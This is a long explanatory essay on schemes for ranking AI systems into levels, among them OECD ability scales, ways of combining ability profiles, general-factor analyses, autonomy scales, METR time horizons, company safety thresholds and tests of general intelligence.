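The OECD has separate five-level scales for language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, vision, manipulation of objects, robotic intelligence, and "knowledge, learning and memory". Level 5 generally means performing about as well as people or better. The OECD calls the scales a beta version and expects to revise them.

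The next table summarizes the scale for knowledge, learning and memory.

| Level | What the system does | Example tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores structured data and retrieves it with exact queries | Accounting, managing schedules |
| 2 | Searches loosely organized information for likely matches | Online shopping, travel planning |
| 3 | Learns meanings from huge datasets and applies them to new situations, but can't learn in real time | Writing stories, programming |
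| 4 | Learns gradually from the world and from other agents, and looks for gaps in its own knowledge | Household tasks, supporting the elderly |
| 5 | Combines many kinds of knowledge, learning and memory, and adapts as flexibly as a person | Scientific research, arguing legal cases |

The OECD puts language models at level 3 of this scale. Christian Lebiere, who wrote the scale, based the ratings on how systems are designed, but he also suggests measurements that researchers could develop, such as how accurately a system generalizes what it has learned. For now, the scale is much like Denning and Lewis's hierarchy, which also places machines by how they work.

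The scale has a similar weakness, because the way a system learns doesn't determine which tasks it can do. A model with fixed weights that proves an important new theorem is doing scientific research, a level 5 task, with level 3 learning. The scale also combines three abilities, so it has a smaller version of the problem with an overall level. An ordinary database is at level 1, although it can remember millions of records more exactly than any person.

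Very different systems can share a level on the OECD's other scales too. GPT-4o and AIBO, a social robot made by Sony, are both at level 2 for social interaction. AIBO has a body and a basic identity. GPT-4o has neither, but it is better at remembering and at solving social problems.

The scales also overlap. A level 5 language system must keep learning continuously, a level 4 problem solver must learn from experience, and a level 4 vision system must improve through feedback. A system without lasting learning therefore scores lower on at least four of the nine scales, and averaging the nine levels would count the same weakness several times.

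Many of the ratings are based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they are badly out of date. For instance, the OECD wrote that language models struggle with reasoning. The scales could still be useful if experts rated newer systems on them.

The three designs also disagree about which abilities to include. Speed is one of Hendrycks's domains, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, partly because it depends on hardware. The OECD gives creativity its own scale, while Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate and measure it objectively. Even a profile, which avoids the question of how to add up abilities, therefore depends on a choice of which ones to measure.

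### One profile, three levels

Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on nine of Burnell's faculties and at the 20th on learning. The thresholds from Google DeepMind's earlier levels, the 50th percentile for Competent and the 90th for Expert, then give three different results:

| Rule | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.5 | 2 (Competent) |
| Median | 95 | 3 (Expert) |
| Minimum | 20 | 1 (Emerging) |

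The weakness doesn't affect the median, and the system would still be an Expert if it dropped to the 20th percentile on three more faculties. The minimum depends only on the weakest faculty, so the system would stay at level 1 even if it reached the 99th percentile on the other nine.

Averaging percentiles treats equal steps in rank as equal steps in ability, which they aren't. On a bell curve, moving from the 89th to the 99th percentile takes more than four times as much improvement as moving from the 50th to the 60th. We can instead average each faculty's distance from the human average. The 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above it and the 20th is 0.84 below, so the mean for the ten faculties is 1.40 above. That is the 92nd percentile for a single faculty, which would make the system an Expert.

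The system's overall average ranks above even the 92nd percentile of people's overall averages, because few people are at the 95th percentile on nine faculties at once and most people's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. If every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the system's average is better than about 97% of people's. The mean could therefore reasonably be 87.5, 92 or 97, depending on what we average and whom we compare it with.

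*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a stricter way to combine scores. It uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The s's are the scores on n abilities, and a lower p makes low scores count for more. M(p) is the ordinary average when p is 1, approaches the geometric average as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum score as p falls toward minus infinity. The proposed measure is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1. On Hendrycks's scores, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58%. The calculation starts from a slightly higher total for GPT-5.

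A geometric average exposes a serious weakness better than an ordinary average does, but it depends heavily on the tiny number that replaces a zero. Replacing GPT-5's zero for storing memories with 1% instead of 0.0001% would raise its geometric average from about 15% to 39%, although the tests can't distinguish those two values.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also argues that 24% is realistic because it is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, since the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of AGI are not measured in the same unit.

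### Does one general ability explain the scores?

Combining abilities into one scale would matter less if they all rose together. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general factor, *g*, explained this. Researchers now look for the first component, the combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In people, it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

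The figure for AI models is usually higher. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzed 19 language models with scores on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. This is partly because later models are better at everything, but the figure was still 77% after Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time. An earlier study of 591 models, which Krakauer cites, found a figure of 66%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

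Epoch AI found that benchmarks from different categories had a median correlation of 0.68, not much below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. It cautions that comparing models released years apart raises correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension fits 39 benchmarks well. The largest remaining pattern is a second dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude models.

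Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. But the later group has only four models, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically give a share of about 60%, so the drop is little evidence either way.

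A general factor also doesn't have to be a single ability inside the models. More expensive cars tend to have better engines, brakes and seats, so a "general car factor" would fit the data well, but no single part of a car makes all three better. Similarly, a developer with more money can use more compute and more data, which improve many abilities at once. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same internet text, and the companies all try to do well on the same benchmarks.

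Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the correlation between tasks comes from model size, using 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of reasoning and language task. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters. Size therefore explains only part of the correlation, and the rest could come from shared training data, which this analysis doesn't control for.

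In a conventional analysis of the same data, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns considers this factor mainly a proxy for model size. In an analysis that included size and used S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The S-shaped curves gave almost the same result without size (41%, 37% and 14%), so the more even split came mostly from the change of curve. This suggests that the number of factors depends heavily on the statistical method.

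The number of factors found also depends on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis that found three factors with another from that year that found only one. It argues that factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities, and that psychologists took decades to develop such tests for people.

### Abilities that rise together can still be uneven

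A perfect general factor wouldn't make a model equally strong in every ability. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on knowledge and 1, 2 and 3 on storing memories. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, so one number is enough to rank the models, but all three score far higher on knowledge and can store almost no new memories.

Factor analysis explains how models differ from each other, so it can't reveal a weakness that all models share. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing memories, so that domain contributes nothing to the difference between them.

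Haznitrama and colleagues found both a general factor and very uneven abilities. They adapted three psychological tests, including one in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens while avoiding those already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text added no information about the state of the game. The 11 people who took the test scored about 0.98 when they had a record of earlier moves. The models had trouble using information they had been given, whereas people mainly had trouble remembering.

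Even with a general factor, a profile of abilities gives only a partial order, because in many pairs of models each is better at something. Suppose scores on ten abilities follow bell curves and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.68, Epoch AI's median correlation between categories. If we pick two models at random, the chance that one is better at all ten is only about one in three, compared with one in 512 if the abilities were unrelated.

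### When a single level is fair

A single level is a fair summary when one system is at least as good as another at everything. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks's domains, so no reasonable choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. A single level also works fairly well for tracking the overall progress of similar models, since their abilities tend to rise together. For example, a forecaster can use one level instead of ten separate scores to judge whether AI is improving faster this year than last.

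A single level misleads when we compare AI with people, because the two have different patterns of strengths. It also misleads when a use depends on one ability. The system at the 20th percentile for learning might be excellent on a help line where every call is separate, but a poor choice for managing a client's accounts for a year, unless it could keep adequate notes. A system with a low overall level can also still have a dangerous skill.

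The sensible compromise is to publish the profile beside any overall level and to name the weakest ability. Even then, a buyer won't know how much the weakness matters for a particular job. Burnell and colleagues expect each ability to matter for some kinds of real work, but say researchers still have to show which kinds. They recommend testing a system on the work it will do as well.

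## Levels defined by work, independence or danger

Some schemes rank AI systems by the work they can take over, and others by how little supervision they need, how long a task they can finish or how much harm they could do. Employers and governments often care more about these properties than about a score for an ability such as memory. But these properties depend partly on how people use a system, so the same model can rank high in one company and low in another.

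### From chatbots to organizations

By July 2024 OpenAI had shared a five-level scale with its staff, and Bloomberg reproduced it. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels, and Quartz describes the middle three more fully.

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools |
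| 3 | Agents | Act for a user over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Help to develop inventions |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organization |

None of the first four roles clearly requires the others, although each sounds harder than the one before. A self-driving car acts for its passengers but can't solve a doctoral problem. FunSearch produced new mathematics but couldn't carry out tasks for a user over several days. OpenAI could reply that its levels are only for general-purpose systems, but even among those, level 4 may be easier to reach than level 3. A chatbot can help with an invention by suggesting one useful idea, while working for days without a serious mistake takes much more reliability.

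In July 2024 OpenAI's executives thought the company was at level 1 and close to level 2, according to Quartz. The definitions don't give its 2026 models a clear level. At least one has produced major results in mathematics, which more than meets the wording of level 4. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's data on its own staff's work to estimate the length of tasks that the models complete 80% of the time. The figures imply about 12 minutes, far short of the several days in level 3. The models may therefore have reached level 4 before level 3.

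In the 2024 book *The Last AI*, S. M. Sohn ranks AI by what it is in charge of. Denning and Lewis summarize the four levels in *Communications of the ACM*. At level 1, AI fills human business roles, as a copilot or assistant. At level 2, it fills machine business roles, as an agent or butler. At level 3 it runs companies, and at level 4 it runs governments. Sohn expects automation to make basic necessities cheap and abundant, and eventually to produce organizations with no people.

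Denning and Lewis take this seriously as a forecast, but they expect it to end in "human subjugation by unintelligent machines". They think the process is well under way at all four levels. Their examples include automated customer service at level 3 and automated bureaucracy at level 4. They call OpenAI's levels "a business plan for the new singularity".

Some of their examples overstate how much control the system has, because a company with automated customer service still has people running it. But the examples show a weakness in the ladder, which ranks systems by how much authority people have given them. A government could let a simple rule-based program decide who receives benefits, and that program would be near the top of Sohn's ladder but at level 1 of Denning and Lewis's hierarchy.

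The criticism fits OpenAI's levels less well. Denning and Lewis's table also lists these levels as things that machines are "in charge of", but a chatbot isn't in charge of anything. They object mainly to the future OpenAI is aiming for, which is a separate issue from whether the levels are in the right order.

Neither ladder refers to learning. An organization relies on what it has learned about its customers, its suppliers and its own mistakes, so AI at OpenAI's level 5 would presumably need lasting learning. The definition doesn't include it, and a one-day test wouldn't detect its absence.

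### Independence is partly a choice

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper on levels of AGI has a second scale, for autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes another, adapted from the driving levels. Both scales run from 0 to 5.

| Level | Google DeepMind | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI: a person does everything | The system acts only as the user dictates |
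| 1 | Tool: a person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Does a single task, and the user directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | Consultant: plays a substantial role, but only when asked | Does a range of tasks while the user stays ready to take over |
| 3 | Collaborator: works with a person as an equal | Does most tasks but needs the user's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Expert: leads the work, with guidance from a person | Does everything in certain circumstances, and the user oversees the rest |
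| 5 | Agent: works on its own | Does everything without oversight |

Suppose a company uses a model to answer customers' emails. In the first month, an employee approves every reply. In the second, the model sends routine replies itself and asks an employee about refunds, and in the third it sends everything without asking. Its weights haven't changed, but it has gone from about level 2 to level 3 and then to level 5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, only because the company trusts it more. A careless company could also give full autonomy to a system that constantly makes mistakes.

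Google DeepMind's researchers partly allow for this by saying that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but that people may still prefer a lower level for a particular task. For example, a writer might want a very capable model only to correct spelling.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity to act without outside direction, but their ratings also reflect what people happen to do for a system. They put AlphaGo at level 3 partly because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. A short program could start the games instead, which would make AlphaGo more autonomous but no better at Go.

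Levels could come closer to measuring a pure capability if they were based on how much independence a system can have before its errors become unacceptable, but they would still depend on the job as well as the model. If a company tolerates one serious mistake in 1,000 email replies, a model that makes one in 200 needs someone to check its work, and a model that makes one in 5,000 doesn't. A hospital might tolerate only one in 100,000, so the second model would need supervision there.

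This dependence on the job is an advantage for rules about supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic reviews for agents at level 1, and for agents at level 4, continuous monitoring with a way to override them. They don't think full autonomy is a desirable goal unless the system is contained, limited and reliably aligned with what people want.

Their four scales are autonomy, generality, efficacy (how much an agent can change the world) and goal complexity (how complicated an aim it can pursue). They rated four systems, all now old.

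| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles give a partial order that ranks only three of the six pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale, and Waymo's car is above AlphaGo on all four. But the car can't be ranked against either chatbot, because it is more independent and has more effect on the world but does fewer kinds of task.

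The efficacy scale combines how much an agent can change with whether it acts in a simulation, through people or on physical objects. An agent with minor powers is at level 1 in a simulation, level 2 if it works through people and level 3 if it can move physical objects. Each increase in its powers adds one level. An agent with minor powers over physical objects therefore ties with one that has complete control of a simulated world. This scoring treats a step on one ordinal scale as equal to a step on the other, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need to change. Software that transfers money by itself has no obvious place on the scale, since it acts neither through people nor on physical objects.

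This scheme has no separate scale for learning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat memory as raising goal complexity, and say that models limited to a single episode are much worse at pursuing long-term goals. They also warn that adding tools or memory can change an agent's whole profile, so they favor reassessing agents regularly in each deployment. An agent that learns on the job would need regular reassessment even if its developers changed nothing.

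### How METR measures task length

METR ranks AI agents by the length of task they can complete, in human working time. Richard Ngo's t-AGI uses the same idea, and METR turned it into a measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where nobody's time is reliable, METR uses an estimate.
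2. An AI agent tries each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve reaches 50%.

We can write the curve as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

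GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures make b about 0.8. The curve then predicts 36% success on tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it has too few very short tasks to measure them accurately.

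The difference between 50% and 80% matters a lot for work that has several stages. If a job consists of five tasks that must all succeed, an agent with a 50% chance at each task finishes the job about 3% of the time, while one with an 80% chance finishes it about 33% of the time.

However, the 80% horizon is read from a fitted curve, not measured separately. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, which must fit both easy and hard tasks. If an agent gets better at tasks it usually fails, the best-fitting curve can become flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the agent hasn't got worse at anything.

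A 50% horizon is also an average, and a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of that length. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart in advance would get much more out of the model than the average suggests.

### When the tasks run out

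Horizons have grown so fast that METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models.

| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives the figure for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the one for Mythos Preview. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That interval would cover three levels on a ladder with boundaries at an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week.

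METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success is hard to check. METR's staff asked the models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

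Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the method is better for measuring how fast AI is improving than for assigning a model to an exact level.

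Another problem is that tasks can be long for different reasons. *How to game the METR plot* argues that one important range of lengths had only 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, which companies train their models on heavily. Longer tasks in such fields often need more specialized knowledge as well as more time. Suppose a security task takes a person ten hours, nine of them spent learning an obscure file format. For a model that already knows the format, this is a one-hour task, so success is poor evidence that the model can keep a long project on track. A model could also fail a long task only because it lacked one fact. To separate the effects of length and knowledge, testers need long tasks that require only common knowledge and short ones that require rare knowledge. METR does exclude some artificially long tasks. For example, it counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems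 as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

METR's tasks are also much tidier than most jobs. Naam converts capability-index scores into time horizons and estimates that the best model on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from work inside the company and 177 times Google's, which is about nine minutes. As Naam discusses, part of the difference could come from requests that nobody could fulfill. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But such requests are unlikely to explain the whole difference, and other evidence also suggests that models do less well on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

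METR's time horizon includes some learning, because each step of a long task can reveal something the agent needs for the next. But METR compares the agent with people who are new to the project, such as contractors or recent hires. After six months a recent hire knows the project well, while an agent without lasting learning has to learn it again each time. The horizon doesn't measure that difference, although it may matter more to an employer than whether the agent can do tasks that take people 12 hours or 16.

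### Thresholds for danger

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and what the company plans to do when its AI reaches them. All three cover help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's also cover cyberattacks. The table compares their thresholds for automating AI research.

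| Framework | Thresholds for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress at twice the normal pace because of AI |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress substantially faster than in the past because of a model, or a model that could replace any Google team working on AI at a similar cost |
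| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A model that is weak at most tasks could still cross one of these thresholds because, unlike general levels, they don't rank systems overall. Each threshold comes with precautions. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High and while it develops one rated Critical.

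For weapons risks, the evidence includes tests of specialized knowledge, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and studies that compare what people can do with and without it. The comparison has to specify what people could already do. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so the standard doesn't change as other AI systems improve.

A company may also act without proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would provide significant help with such weapons. For safety, it makes sense to assume the highest level that the evidence can't exclude, though a forecaster would want the most likely level.

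### A threshold that Anthropic met in advance

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration.

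The policy requires two years of normal progress in one year. AI, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that better methods and more training compute each normally contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, and experimental compute stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labor, because √9 = 3. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, and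 perhaps ten by now, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

The observed evidence was already close to the threshold. In August Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, according to Zinner, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

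METR also investigated Anthropic's more recent progress and found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, concluded from the findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

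The filing was about the company's rate of progress, so it is compatible with judgments that a particular model hasn't reached the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the company didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR (2026) also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

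Relying on expectations is reasonable for a warning. Benchmark results describe existing models, so a company that waited for them might act months too late. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But nobody can verify an expectation by testing a current model, and the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Another company with the same evidence could forecast slower progress and declare that it hadn't met the threshold. Publishing the forecast, with a date and a number, would at least let outsiders check later whether it was right.

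Companies mostly test for the weapons and cyberattack thresholds before they release a model, so a system with lasting learning could cross one after release. The threshold for accelerated research captures a kind of learning by the whole company. When Mythos 5.2 helps train its successor, its own weights stay the same, but Anthropic gains a more capable model. If M in L(M) is the company, including its staff, models and computers, faster progress means M can learn more tasks in a year. Denning and Lewis put such combinations of people and machines at level 6, but their hierarchy would keep a company at that level even if its progress doubled in speed.

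## How a claimed level is tested

Anthropic based its claim about accelerated research on a forecast, but most claims about levels concern an existing system, so they are testable. Placing a system on a level takes two results, a pass at that level and a failure at the next one up, though people who announce a level usually report only the pass.

Tests are much better at showing that a system has reached at least a given level than at showing that it goes no higher. If a system does a task under fair conditions, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a bad prompt, the wrong tools or too little time.

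Either result can also be due to luck. Suppose a level requires success on 90% of a large class of tasks, and the examiners test 20 of them and require 18 successes. A system that succeeds 80% of the time would pass about one time in five. A system that succeeds exactly 90% of the time, and so belongs at the level, would fail about one time in three. A longer exam helps only with systems that aren't close to the boundary. With 200 tasks and a pass mark of 180, the weaker system would almost never pass, but the borderline one would fail nearly half the time.

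### Single tests of general intelligence

Researchers have proposed many pass-or-fail tests for general intelligence, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game in 1950. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman explains that Turing found "intelligent" too vague to argue about and replaced it with something testable. Brockman was more struck by Turing's doubt, in the same paper, that anyone could write down all the rules for good conversation, and by his suggestion to build a "child machine" that a teacher would train with rewards and punishments. Turing expected a machine to pass the imitation game by learning, although the game scores only results.

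In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's imitation game with five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. A machine can pass for a stranger in a short chat, but five minutes is too short to find out whether it can learn much. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models when discussing GPT-6 Astra.

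The same was true of the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain from its design. This was hard when people wrote all of a program's rules. But nobody can trace most of what a large neural network writes back to its design, so the test may now be far too easy.

Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, proposed the employment test in 2005. Machines pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress is the share of those jobs they do acceptably. Nilsson hoped for a single system that people could teach to do any of these jobs, rather than a separate program for each, so his test is partly a test of learning. Nobody has run it across the whole economy. OpenAI's GDPval is a smaller substitute with tasks from 44 occupations, but EconoTimes (2026) reports that the company published no GDPval result for Astra. In Epoch AI's trial on real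 work, none of the six models met the standard for an employee.

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a robot could walk into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the machine, the coffee and a mug, and work out how to use them. In 2024 the company Figure showed a robot making coffee after training on ten hours of demonstrations, but the coffee machine was not new to the robot, which removed most of the difficulty. Passing the test would be good evidence of practical common sense, but a model without a body fails automatically, however intelligent it is.

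The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the robot-student test, in which a machine enrolls at a university, takes the same classes as people and earns a degree. Current models can pass many exams, so the hard part is probably remembering the first year's material in the third. The AGI Society published its assessment a week after Astra's release, so the model almost certainly had not passed this test.

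In 2023, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis proposed a replacement test, which a system passes for a particular task and setting if it can successfully take over from whoever or whatever does the task now. Self-driving taxis are a good candidate for passing. Waymo research listed by the AGI Society, covering 56.7 million miles, found that the company's cars had a far lower rate of crashes with injuries than human drivers. The test can clearly show whether a system can do one job, but even a hundred passes wouldn't establish generality unless the jobs were a fair sample of all jobs.

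At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Several are things many people can do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others are professional tasks, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Three more require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries.

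A system that did all seven of the other tasks would fail, because it needs one of these three to reach eight. Hardly anyone could pass. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That is a fair criticism of the test as a minimum standard, but a pass would be very strong evidence of generality. The judges haven't ruled yet, but AI has clearly made progress on at least two of the tasks, learning new games and turning written proofs into a form a computer can check.

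### A learning test with equal budgets

None of these tests ranks machines by learning power, and Denning and Lewis, who called their ranking quantifiable, never proposed one that does. Suppose someone claims that machine A belongs on a higher level than machine B. Examiners could test the claim like this:

1. They write 40 tasks that neither machine has met, such as playing an invented card game or translating an invented language. They do this after both machines' training has ended, and keep the tasks secret.
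2. They examine both machines before any study and replace every task that either can already do.
3. They give both the same study material, the same number of practice attempts and the same amount of computing.
4. They set an exam with new problems from each task. A week later, they set another in a new session to find out whether the learning lasted.
5. They reset both machines and repeat the test at several budgets, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

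Let's say a machine has learned a task if it scores at least 80% on the exam. The table gives invented results for one budget.

| | B learned the task | B didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A learned the task** | 18 | 10 |
| **A didn't** | 2 | 10 |

A learned 28 tasks and B learned 20, but these totals aren't enough to rank A above B, because B learned two tasks that A didn't. Each machine would outrank the other under Denning and Lewis's 2024 wording, while neither would under the strict rule that L(B) must lie inside L(A).

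A may have failed those two tasks by chance. If a machine that can learn a task passes the exam 95% of the time, A should fail one or two of the 30 tasks even if it can learn them all. The examiners should repeat the test with fresh problems on the 12 tasks where the machines differed. If A passes both of its failed tasks on the repeat, and B still can't learn some of its ten, the result supports the claim at this budget. If A fails either of its two again, the claim is probably false, since a machine that can learn a task would fail it twice only one time in 400.

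If B leads at another budget, the claim holds only for the budgets at which A leads. If A leads at every budget, the most such a test can establish is that A has more learning power on tasks like these.

Prior training is the hardest problem. A language model has been trained on the rules of thousands of card games, so it will learn an invented one much faster than a network with random weights. The exam in step 2 doesn't detect this advantage, because both machines score zero before they see the rules. The result therefore depends as much on each machine's prior training as on how it learns.

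Denning and Lewis rank training methods, so the fairest test of their hierarchy would start two networks of the same size from random weights and train each by a different method. This is affordable only for small networks, and the ranking could change for large ones. It is also unclear what would count as the same study material, since AlphaZero can't use a textbook and a face-recognition network can't use a practice opponent. Someone who wants to know which product will learn a new job faster should instead test the finished machines and treat their earlier training as part of the product.

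Epoch AI has run a test with some of these features. It had AI systems play Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative card game, 10 or 30 times in a row. It gave them the rulebook, a card database and a map, and encouraged them to take notes. Their goal was to do well in the last 20% of the games, so in a run of 30, the first 24 were practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement and stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21.

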